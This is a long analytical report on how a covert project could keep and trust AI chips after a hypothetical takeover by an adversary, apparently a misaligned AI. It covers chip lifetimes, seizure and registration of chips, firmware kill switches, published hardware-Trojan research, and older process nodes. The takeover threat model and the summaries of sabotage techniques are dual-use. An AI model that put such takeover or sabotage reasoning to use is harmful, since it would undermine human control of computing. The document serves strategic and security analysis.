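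Cui and colleagues (2025), whose results appear in the compilation, followed Delta's A100s for 895 days and its H100s for 146 days in ordinary use. The H100s had far fewer faults in their control hardware than the A100s, but serious memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip, at about one a year for every ten chips. The chips' recovery systems handled 92 percent of these errors, which would leave under 1 percent of chips a year with an unresolved error.

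Less reassuringly, the same study found that eight attempts by the 608 H100s to switch to spare memory failed, equivalent to 3.3 percent a year. The A100s had no such failures in a much longer period. The 92 percent figure may look better because it includes errors that the chip contained without repairing the memory. With only eight failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5 percent a year.

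Older supercomputers have run long enough to show how many chips survive several years of use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered its cabinets from below. In the bottom section, more than 95 percent of the chips survived three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the chips in that section's lowest positions still worked, compared with a little over 60 percent in its highest positions.

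If the losses were steady, the coolest chips failed at about 1.7 percent a year and the warmest at about 8 percent. The original study tried to account for some chips that Titan's operators replaced before they failed.

Titan's successor, Summit, used more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set, though they might have replaced a few percent of the chips each year without anyone reporting it. The chips in both machines drew much less power than an H100, so newer chips may not last as long.

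Other evidence suggests that chips can last many years. Microsoft's cloud ran one generation of Nvidia chips for nine years, and Google has kept TPUs in full use for seven or eight. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server. The competing claim that AI chips last "three years at most" is poorly sourced. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google architect, probably from a paid interview.

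### How fast a hoard would shrink

If a fixed fraction *f* of the chips fails permanently each year, the number left after *t* years is

*N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f)ᵗ*

where *N₀* is the number at the start. For a hoard of 10,000 working chips:

| Years | 2% a year | 4% a year | 6% a year | 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 9,600 | 9,400 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 9,410 | 8,850 | 8,310 | 7,540 |
| 5 | 9,040 | 8,150 | 7,340 | 6,240 |
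| 10 | 8,170 | 6,650 | 5,390 | 3,890 |

Even if every chip and memory fault in Meta's run is counted as permanent, which gives a failure rate of 9 percent a year, about 62 percent of the hoard would still work after five years. The ten-year estimates are less reliable because the formula assumes a constant failure rate, while H100s gradually use up their spare memory rows and may fail faster as they age.

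The project might also start with worse chips than average, because owners are most willing to part with faulty or slow machines. Meta found that 1.2 percent of the servers in one cluster were "lemons" that kept failing without any obvious cause, and they were involved in 13 percent of daily jobs. Microsoft tested more than 24,000 A100s while building a cluster and found a fault or poor performance in about one server in ten. The project would need to test every machine it got and would probably reject some.

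Failed chips also take working ones out of service, because AI chips usually come eight to a server. At a 4 percent annual failure rate, 28 percent of servers would have at least one dead chip after a year, and about 80 percent would after five years. If the software needed complete servers, only about 240 of a hoard of 1,250 would still be usable by then. Technicians could keep about 1,020 servers fully stocked by moving good chips out of damaged machines. This work is delicate, but the dismantled servers would also supply memory, power supplies and network cards. In Meta's lemon servers, chips were the root cause in only 28 percent of cases, so other spare parts would be at least as useful.

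To keep 10,000 chips running for five years with 4 percent failing each year, the project would need about 2,000 spares, assuming that chips on a shelf don't age. Commercial operators manage with about 5 percent spares because they can replace a failed chip within days. Unless electricity was the limit, it would usually be better to run nearly all the chips from the start and accept the decline, because spares do no work in the early years, when the project's computing is worth most relative to the adversary's.

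Running chips more gently should make them last longer. Titan's record suggests that good cooling can greatly reduce failures, and Meta replaced chips about three times as often in one of its clusters as in another, probably because the workloads differed. Slowing a chip down also cuts its power use proportionally more than its speed, which would make a hidden site cooler and easier to supply with electricity. But nobody has published how much longer an H100 lasts at reduced power.

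### When old chips stop being useful

Companies usually stop using chips for their most demanding work long before the chips fail. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last known model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time, ranked by training compute. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used this way, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Some chips were used to train smaller notable models for up to 6.5 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so at the 3.9-year median, its use for the largest models would end around 2026.

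Those companies replaced their chips because they could buy better ones, which the project couldn't. An H100 that still works in 2032 will do as many operations a second as it did in 2022. If 4 percent failed each year and utilisation was 40 percent, 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, or 10²⁷ over ten. If the rival AI's job doesn't get harder, the old chips can still do it.

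Limited electricity might force some chips out of use sooner. In its argument about resale, CITP notes that an owner with limited power will eventually earn more by replacing old chips with efficient new ones, even if the old ones work perfectly. A hidden site also has limited power, because a larger supply is easier to notice. A100s draw almost three times as much power as B200s with the same total computing capacity, so the project should prefer a few new chips to many old ones, if it can choose.

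### A shrinking hoard and a growing adversary

The growth in the adversary's computing power would hurt the project much more than wear on the project's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Suppose the takeover had happened in mid-2026, and the adversary controlled the whole stock of 31 million H100-equivalents and lost none of it. Suppose also that annual additions, which were 19 million in the previous year, kept growing at this rate. The project starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents and loses 4 percent a year.

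| Years after takeover | Adversary's H100-equivalents | Project's | Adversary's for each one of the project's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 million | 10,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 79 million | 9,600 | 8,200 |
| 2 | 197 million | 9,200 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 494 million | 8,800 | 56,000 |

The project's position relative to the adversary becomes 18 times worse in three years, and it would become 16 times worse even if none of the project's chips failed. Better maintenance would therefore hardly change that position, although it would increase the total computing the project could do.

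Growth might not continue at this rate. Epoch AI expected AI companies' capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and doubted that computing could keep expanding so fast without dramatic economic changes. An entrenched AI might cause those changes by putting much more of the economy into chipmaking. But it might also disrupt the plants and lose some of the people who know how to run them. If additions stayed at 19 million a year, the project's position would become only about three times worse in three years. If production stopped, both sides' hardware would wear out at similar rates and the ratio would barely change.

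### Seizure, registration and trade-ins

The adversary could reduce the project's supply by collecting the existing chips or recording who has them. Most of this would be easy, because seven companies (the five largest owners, plus CoreWeave and xAI) had 78 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, and an adversary powerful enough to run the chip industry could probably control them. It would then have to collect or record the chips held by a few large groups of Chinese owners, the smaller cloud companies and thousands of small sites.

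A compulsory register would probably record most of the remaining chips, because most owners would have no reason to hide them. If it missed 1 percent of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by others, about 34,000 would remain unregistered, more than three times what the project would need to train its own model. But these would belong to many people, some of whom had forgotten an old server or moved it without telling anyone. The project would have to find these owners before the adversary did, and any of them could report the project.

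The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave a larger gap because it lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. Gaming cards would be even harder to register because so many people own them. The adversary could set a lower limit, but then it would have to check far more owners.

An adversary that made all the new chips might not need force to collect the old ones. It could offer one new chip for every two or three old ones, and many owners would gladly accept because the new chip would do the same work with less electricity. A trade-in scheme would look like an ordinary sales promotion, and it would remove the cheap, half-forgotten machines that the project was most likely to get. Anyone who refused a good offer would also draw attention to themselves.

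The adversary's degree of control affects access to old chips as well as new ones. If the adversary controlled only production, small owners could still sell to whomever they liked, and a project with enough money might gather several thousand H100-equivalents from resellers, failed companies and universities that were upgrading. Gathering ten thousand would probably require help from at least one sizeable cloud company.

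With supply control, resale would be illegal or closely watched, so the project would depend on owners willing to take a risk for it. If small sites hold 300,000 H100-equivalents and the project could reach 1% of them, it would have 3,000. That would be enough to adapt and run an existing model, with some computing left over for experiments. The project would have to gather most of these chips before the register was complete, because removing a chip afterwards would leave a gap in the records. An adversary that could disable old chips through their firmware might not need to collect them.

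## Could the project trust chips that the adversary made or can reach?

A hoard of chips helps the project only if the chips keep running, compute correctly and don't reveal where they are. The adversary could make a chip stop working or report its presence, which might lead searchers to the site. It could also leave the chip running but have it corrupt the project's results or leak the project's data, including the weights of the rival AI.

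An adversary could do much of this with software alone. An AI chip depends on its firmware and on drivers, the programs through which a computer's operating system controls it. Servers also contain small management processors with their own firmware. The manufacturers regularly send out updates, and an adversary that controlled them could hide a harmful change in an update. A hidden malicious change to the chip's circuits, called a hardware Trojan, takes much longer to make, but reinstalling the software can't undo it.

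| What the chip does | Least change required | Network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its presence | Firmware, drivers or management software | Required |
| Stops on command | Firmware or drivers | Required |
| Stops when its licence expires | Firmware, though a lock in the silicon is harder to remove | Not required |
| Corrupts results | Drivers or firmware, though a Trojan in the silicon is harder to find | Not required |
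| Leaks data | Drivers or firmware | Required, unless someone carries the data out or measures the chip's signals nearby |

### Chips that need permission to run

A shutdown command can't reach a machine that never goes online. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that runs only while it has permission. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each generate a random number, which the owner passes to an authority. The authority returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and allows a set number of operations. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks something essential, such as addition or the movement of data. The allowance also falls to zero whenever the chip loses power.

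These locks would take up little space. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie describes a design, not a working chip, but it is mainly meant to stop an opponent much like the covert project: a secret, non-state group with a budget of around $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. If the adversary built such locks into new chips, the project would need the adversary's permission to use them.

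Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses firmware and the security hardware already on chips, which would be quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to physical attack. Other treaty researchers also doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that remote location checks would require new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of chips.

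These weaknesses help the project because the adversary couldn't be sure that a lock added to an old chip would hold. But they could also give the adversary more ways to attack any old chip it could reach over a network. The adversary might not need a flaw, since modern Nvidia chips accept firmware that carries the company's digital signature. An adversary that controlled Nvidia could sign a harmful update, and a chip made years earlier would accept it as genuine.

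### The H20 dispute and the Farewell affair

China has already faced the problem of relying on chips from a supplier it distrusts. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over "backdoor" risks because it feared that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator gave indirect grounds, citing American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*) and American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

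Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, CTV News reported. In August, David Reber wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Sixteen months after the summons, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tracking tool compulsory for foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips. This shows how quickly a supplier's policy can change. A buyer who accepted Nvidia's assurance in 2025 would still have had to decide in 2026 whether to install its software. The new requirement doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, because customers know about the tool and it doesn't cover chips as old as the H20.

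The Farewell affair of the 1980s is a possible precedent for deliberate sabotage. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, gave France about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme to acquire Western technology. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, a White House official, proposed giving Soviet buyers some of the items they wanted, but with hidden defects. In a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, Weiss wrote that doctored chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline.

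Thomas Reed, a former colleague of Weiss's, wrote in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, that doctored control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article mentions no explosion, and a former KGB officer from the region said poor construction caused the only pipeline blast he knew of that year. Vetrov's leak is well documented, but the public evidence for the sabotage comes mostly from Weiss and Reed. The explosion is doubtful, though their general account of doctored goods is plausible.

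An adversary that knew what the project wanted could use the same tactic. Instead of blocking a black-market sale, it could let a few doctored servers through and wait for them to send back data. This would also make the project distrust its sellers, as a sting operation would.

### How small a Trojan can be

Hardware Trojans are mostly known from research. Nobody had reported one in practice by 2014, when Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues published *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, the longer version of their 2013 conference paper. They studied changes to dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix their output at a constant value while all the wiring looks normal.

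Becker and colleagues applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, but did not manufacture an altered chip. They could reduce the unpredictability of the generator's output from the intended 128 bits to 32 bits, or about 4 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. The output still passed standard tests of randomness. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, so an adversary that used this change could read messages that the project thought were secure.

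In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) put a Trojan into real chips. They added a tiny circuit to a simple 65 nm processor, in space the original design left empty. The circuit stores a little electric charge whenever a particular wire switches, and the charge normally leaks away. A program written to switch the wire very often can make the charge build up, and the circuit then gives an ordinary program full control of the processor.

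The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary programs never triggered it. The circuit occupied less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. In simulation, it used at most half a microwatt, compared with the 17 to 24 milliwatts the processor drew while running those programs. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that measurements of power and other side effects can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth the size of the whole design. In an H100, that minimum would be 8 million to 80 million transistors, and each of Petrie's locks would have only 40,000.

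A2 needs somebody to run the trigger program, which would be difficult on a machine that the adversary can't reach. But a Trojan can be triggered by an internal counter instead. *FINN-Tro* (2026) tested this on a small accelerator built on a reprogrammable chip. Automated design tools inserted the Trojan while converting an AI model into circuits. The Trojan went undetected throughout the design process, then made the model less accurate while keeping its speed close to normal.

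Some damage might not appear for years. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) simulated a change that swaps the inputs of some of a chip's adders. Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, the chip still gives correct answers and passes its tests. But the swap puts more stress on certain transistors, which slow down until the chip starts making errors. After four simulated years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51 percent for image-recognition networks and 14 percent for transformers, the type of network behind language models. This would be a serious problem for a project that planned to use the same chips for five or ten years. However, the result comes from a simulation, and chips running at a lower speed would probably take longer to fail because each operation would have more time to finish.

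A hardware Trojan could ruin a model more easily than it could steer one. A circuit processes numbers without any indication of what they mean, so a Trojan designed before the rival AI existed would have trouble giving that AI a particular goal. *HAMLOCK* (2025) reduces this difficulty by combining a doctored model with a Trojan that only has to compare a few bits. The adversary could doctor open weights for this purpose, so a project that started from them would be safer with a copy saved before the takeover.

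### What microscopes can find

The most direct way to look for a Trojan is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this in 2023 on four chips that one of them had designed. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they made ten changes to each chip's design file and had colleagues search for the differences, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each change added or replaced a cell, one of the small standard blocks that perform a logic operation. The searchers ground away the back of each chip and photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope.

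| Process node | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | All changes found | False alarms for replaced cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 136 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 6 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 11 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 343 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalysed the same images with a better method and found every replaced cell, with only 91 false alarms at 28 nm. But Puschner and colleagues had placed their changes at random, whereas a real attacker would swap cells that look alike. At all four nodes, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different things but are almost impossible to tell apart in the images. The problem was worst at 28 nm, where five pairs were indistinguishable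 by their measure. In a design for a small 28 nm processor, swapping two cells gave every program full privileges.

They expect the problem to be worse at nodes smaller than 28 nm, though they had only one 28 nm chip to judge from. Their remedy for 28 nm is to design the chip without the look-alike cells, which takes only 0.013 percent more area. This has to be done before the chip is made, so it doesn't help someone who has bought a finished H100.

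Imaging a modern AI chip would also take one microscope years. Photographing 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. An H100's processor covers about 800 square millimetres, which at the same rate would take 30,000 hours (nearly three and a half years). Its features are much smaller too, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the time to about fourteen years. Faster microscopes, or many at once, could shorten this, but a covert project is unlikely to have them. These estimates are rough because the 40 nm chip took longer per square millimetre than the 28 nm one.

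The project would then need to check the false alarms. At ten transistors per cell, an H100 would have about 8 billion cells. Even at its 28 nm false-alarm rate, the improved method would wrongly flag about 500,000 of them.

Inspecting a sample of chips destroys them and doesn't prove that the rest of the batch is safe. Suppose the adversary has altered 10 chips in a batch of 1,000. If the project inspects 10 at random, it has a 90 percent chance of missing every altered one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it would have to destroy about 260. One missed chip could reveal the site if it had a way to send a signal.

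Sampling works better if the adversary alters every chip, because any chip inspected would then contain the change. Altering every chip may be easier than altering only some, since the same printing masks serve the whole production run. But the adversary could put a dormant circuit in every chip and later activate it in only some of them, through firmware or settings stored after manufacture. All the chips would look alike under the microscope, and inspectors might mistake the circuit for an ordinary part of the design.

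An even bigger problem is that both imaging studies rely on a trustworthy design file. An adversary that controlled the designer as well as the plant could put the Trojan in the file, and the chip would match it. The project probably wouldn't have Nvidia's design files anyway. It could use a chip made before the takeover as a reference, but only for later chips of the same model. Dorschel and colleagues limit their study to swapped cells because they think no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker, and an adversary that ran the whole chip industry would be close to unrestricted.

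### Chips from before and after the takeover

A chip's circuits are fixed once it is made, so a chip made before the takeover is far easier to trust than one made afterwards. The earlier chip could still have ordinary flaws or a government's backdoor, but the adversary wouldn't have designed them unless it was an AI that had been helping to design chips before anyone realised it was misaligned. In that case, the project might not know the date after which it should stop trusting new hardware.

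Altered silicon would take time to reach buyers. Processors leave the wafer line about sixteen weeks before the finished chips ship, so a takeover on 1 January couldn't affect the processor circuits in chips delivered before late April. The real delay would be longer, because the adversary would have to design the change, make new masks and process new wafers. But the adversary could change the firmware just before a chip ships. For some months after a takeover, new chips would therefore probably have unaltered processors, but their firmware might have been altered.

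Old chips stay trustworthy only if the adversary can't reach them. The project would have to keep the firmware and drivers it already had and forgo later updates, even those that fix real faults. It would also need to know where each machine had been. The adversary could buy a used server, alter it and resell it, and a seller's word or a date on a label wouldn't rule that out. The project could rely much more on a machine that had stayed with one trusted owner since before the takeover than on an identical one from a broker.

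Chips made long after the takeover would be a poor bargain even at a low price. The project couldn't use any that needed licences from the adversary, and it would have no good way to rule out a Trojan in the rest. It might use those for work whose answers are easy to check, but training the rival AI on them would be unwise.

### Isolation, checking and simpler hardware

Keeping the machines off every outside network is the cheapest protection. It stops a chip from reporting its location, receiving a shutdown command or sending data over the internet. But isolated chips can still give wrong results, licences can still expire, and staff still have to bring in files, which can carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably reached isolated computers on USB drives.

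Isolation also conflicts with spreading the chips across many small sites, because sites that train one model together need a network. The project would have to choose between a larger isolated site, which is easier to find, and smaller linked sites, which the adversary might attack remotely. Sites that only run copies of a finished model could be both small and isolated.

The project could catch many wrong results by repeating some of the work on different hardware, such as chips from another company or an older generation. To hide an error in the repeated work, the adversary would have to alter both kinds of chip to produce it. Repeating everything would double the work, and repeating a small sample could miss a Trojan that acts only once.

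Mathematics offers a cheaper check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. Suppose a suspect chip multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a trusted computer picks a random list of zeros and ones, *x*, and tests whether

*A(Bx) = Cx*

If *C* is wrong, each test misses the error at most half the time, so twenty independent tests all miss it less than once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 2 × 10¹² operations and each test takes about 6 × 10⁸, so twenty tests add less than 1 percent to the work. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in the 1970s. An old, ordinary processor could run the tests, though it might be too slow to check the output of thousands of AI chips.

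The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Two chips without Trojans can give slightly different answers just because they add the same numbers in a different order. The check would have to tolerate such differences, so a Trojan could introduce errors of the same size without being detected. Training usually works despite small random errors, but it is unclear how much harm an adversary could do with small, carefully chosen ones. Checking the results also would not reveal that a chip was leaking data.

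Simpler chips are easier to inspect because they have fewer and larger parts. A project that designed its own chip for an older process could leave out look-alike cells, remote-management features and anything else it didn't need. A plant under the adversary's control could still alter the chip, so the safest course would be for the project to build its own plant. It would also need design software from before the takeover, because *FINN-Tro* showed that design tools can insert the Trojan.

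## How much is lost by making chips with older processes?

A covert project that made its own chips, or found an old plant willing to make them, could not use the newest process. Its chips would be slower and need more electricity for the same work. How much it lost would depend on the process it used and on the chip's design and memory.

On a smaller node, more transistors fit on the same area of silicon, and each one switches faster and uses less energy. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives estimates relative to a 12 nm process:

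| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Transistor cost | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first three rows describe the same circuit built on different nodes. A circuit that covers 100 square millimetres at 12 nm covers 22 at 5 nm, so about 4.5 times as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size. At 5 nm the circuit draws 43 percent as much power as at 12 nm, and a signal takes 51 percent as long to pass through it, which would allow almost twice the clock speed.

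A chipmaker can't get all of these gains at once. A chip with 4.5 times as many transistors, each drawing 43 percent as much power, draws nearly twice as much power in total, even at the same clock speed.

The last two rows show costs. A 5 nm wafer costs about twice as much as a 12 nm wafer, but it holds so many more transistors that each transistor costs about half as much. Going from 5 nm to 3 nm saves no power and hardly any money per transistor.

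Real chips have shrunk slightly less than the table suggests. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017, has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre. The 7 nm A100 has 66 million, or 2.5 times as many, as the table predicts. The H100 has 98 million, or 3.8 times as many instead of 4.5. (TSMC's 4 nm process, which the H100 uses, is a refinement of its 5 nm process, so *Defying Moore* treats the H100 as a 5 nm chip.)

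### Could a better design make up the difference?

*Defying Moore* argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could match AI chips made at 5 nm. The argument starts with an estimate of how much a smaller node helps if the design stays the same. Some of a chip's work is limited by arithmetic, some by how fast data arrives from memory, and some by other delays. If *a*, *m* and *d* are the shares of the old chip's running time that go to each, and *A*, *M* and *D* are how many times faster the new chip does each kind of work, then

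*speed-up = 1 ÷ (a/A + m/M + d/D)*

From 12 nm to 3 nm, the researchers assumed that arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, because of denser transistors and a faster clock. Memory-limited work doesn't speed up at all, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, need not depend on the processor's node. In their middle case, work limited by other delays becomes about 2.6 times faster. For language models they used shares of 64 percent arithmetic, 26 percent memory and 10 percent other delays, which gives

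*1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9*

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise this only to about 3.3. From 12 nm to 5 nm, the gain is 2.6.

The researchers checked the formula by predicting how much faster the A100 would be than the V100. For BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, the formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 times, and they measured 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 and they measured 1.2.

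The result depends heavily on the share of time spent on arithmetic. The 64 percent figure is for a hypothetical 3 nm chip twice as fast as an H100, but the formula uses the share on the older chip. On the V100, arithmetic took 72 percent of BERT's running time, which gives a speed-up of 3.2. The share can be higher still when training a much larger model. At 90 percent arithmetic and 10 percent memory, the speed-up from 12 nm to 3 nm would be about 6. The 2.9 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for small models but not an upper limit.

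The second part of the argument concerns a chip design called Galileo. Nvidia's chips serve many purposes, so they include hardware that AI doesn't need, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. They also move numbers in and out of memory more than necessary. Galileo leaves out that hardware and passes data directly between neighbouring parts of the chip. The researchers simulated two 12 nm versions and compared them with published or measured results for Nvidia's chips.

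The smaller version had about the same peak speed as an A100 on 59 percent of the silicon area. It trained a set of standard test models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 on average, because its arithmetic circuits were idle less of the time. The larger version was meant to match the H100, but its size was limited by the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one piece. Its peak was 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 756 trillion for the H100 tested, but it still trained the models 1.1 times as fast on average.

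That average includes models for recognising images and speech. On BERT, the test closest to a modern language model, the larger Galileo was slower than the H100. The researchers attribute this to the H100's ability to switch to 8-bit numbers, an ability a 12 nm chip could also have. They used a 350-watt version of the H100. The other H100 figures in these sections are based on the 700-watt version, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second.

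Nobody has built a Galileo chip, and the tests covered training on one machine only. The design also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with two stacks in the smaller version and four in the larger, and advanced packaging to connect them. A project whose supply an adversary controls would have trouble getting the memory and packaging, so it couldn't count on Galileo's results even if it had a 12 nm plant.

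The project also could not make a stolen H100 design at an older plant. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designers create a chip for one particular node, using technical data from the plant that will make it. *Defying Moore* puts the usual time from a detailed design to a working chip at about 18 months. The project would also have to write software for its new chip, which the researchers acknowledge is a significant hurdle.

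### What older chips cost to make and run

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made an influential early estimate of the cost of old nodes in their 2020 report *AI Chips*. They imagined a large 5 nm AI chip with 90.7 billion transistors and an area of 610 square millimetres (雷锋网, *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?*, 2020), then calculated what the same number of transistors would cost at older nodes, where they take up more silicon. The table gives their results, as reproduced in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*.

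| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

In Khan and Mann's model, a 16/12 nm chip costs only 1.4 times as much as a 5 nm chip before design, packaging and testing. Those steps bring the 5 nm total to $426. The main added cost of older nodes in the model is electricity. Khan and Mann concluded that using older AI chips makes overall costs and delays at least ten times greater.

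That conclusion applies less to 12 nm chips than it might seem. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) summarised the result as a tenfold advantage for "state-of-the-art" chips over a three-year life, but it counted everything at 16 nm and below as state of the art, so the tenfold penalty is for chips made with processes older than 16 nm.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells a rival cost model, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that Khan and Mann's wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, and that they had miscalculated the wear on equipment. He agreed that the errors were smaller than a factor of ten. Correcting them would make newer nodes look more economical relative to older ones.

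More recent price reports suggest that newer processes don't make transistors cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives the reported price of a 2 nm wafer as up to $30,000, and its *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a Google chart in which the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 28 nm. *Defying Moore*'s table, however, shows the cost per transistor halving between 12 nm and 5 nm. In either case, the cost of manufacturing transistors is not a strong reason to avoid 12 nm.

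Electricity is also a smaller share of the cost than Khan and Mann's model implies. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 300-watt chip uses about $790 of electricity in three years, nearly twice the $426 that their 5 nm chip costs to produce. But buyers pay the market price, which is about $30,000 for an H100 according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. At 1.5 kilowatts, including supporting equipment, an H100 would use about $3,900 of electricity in three years, or 13 percent of its price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* describes electricity as an almost negligible part of the cost of a data centre.

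For a covert project, the electricity bill matters much less than the chance that somebody notices the load.

### Four chips, from 28 nm to 4 nm

The table compares Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which went into service in 2015, with three generations of Nvidia chips to show how much progress has come from smaller nodes. It lists each chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second.

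| Chip | Node | Operations | Format | Power | Operations per watt | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 28 nm | 92 | 8-bit | 75 W | 1.2 | 34 GB/s |
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 | 16-bit | 300 W | 0.42 | 900 GB/s |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 16-bit | 400 W | 0.78 | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 4 nm | 989 | 16-bit | 700 W | 1.4 | 3,350 GB/s |

The first TPU seems to do well for its age because it worked only with small whole numbers. It could run finished models but not train them. On 8-bit numbers, the H100 does about 2.8 trillion operations a second per watt, 2.3 times as many as the TPU.

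The H100 is 7.9 times as fast as the V100 but draws 2.3 times as much power, so it does 3.4 times as much work per watt. According to *Defying Moore*'s table, the smaller node should account for a factor of about 2.3 in this efficiency gain. The remaining factor of 1.5 would come from better design.

Some of Nvidia's largest performance gains came with almost no change in the manufacturing process. The V100 was six times as fast as its predecessor, the 16 nm P100, which performed 21 trillion operations a second. Its transistors were hardly smaller, but Nvidia had added circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. More recently, Nvidia moved from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell while staying on TSMC's 4 nm technology, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in a report on chip exports (IFP). The Blackwell B200 is as fast as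 2.5 H100s and uses a third less power than those H100s combined.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) how much different improvements had contributed to making the company's chips 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping some of the zeros in a model, and only 2.5 to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm processes.

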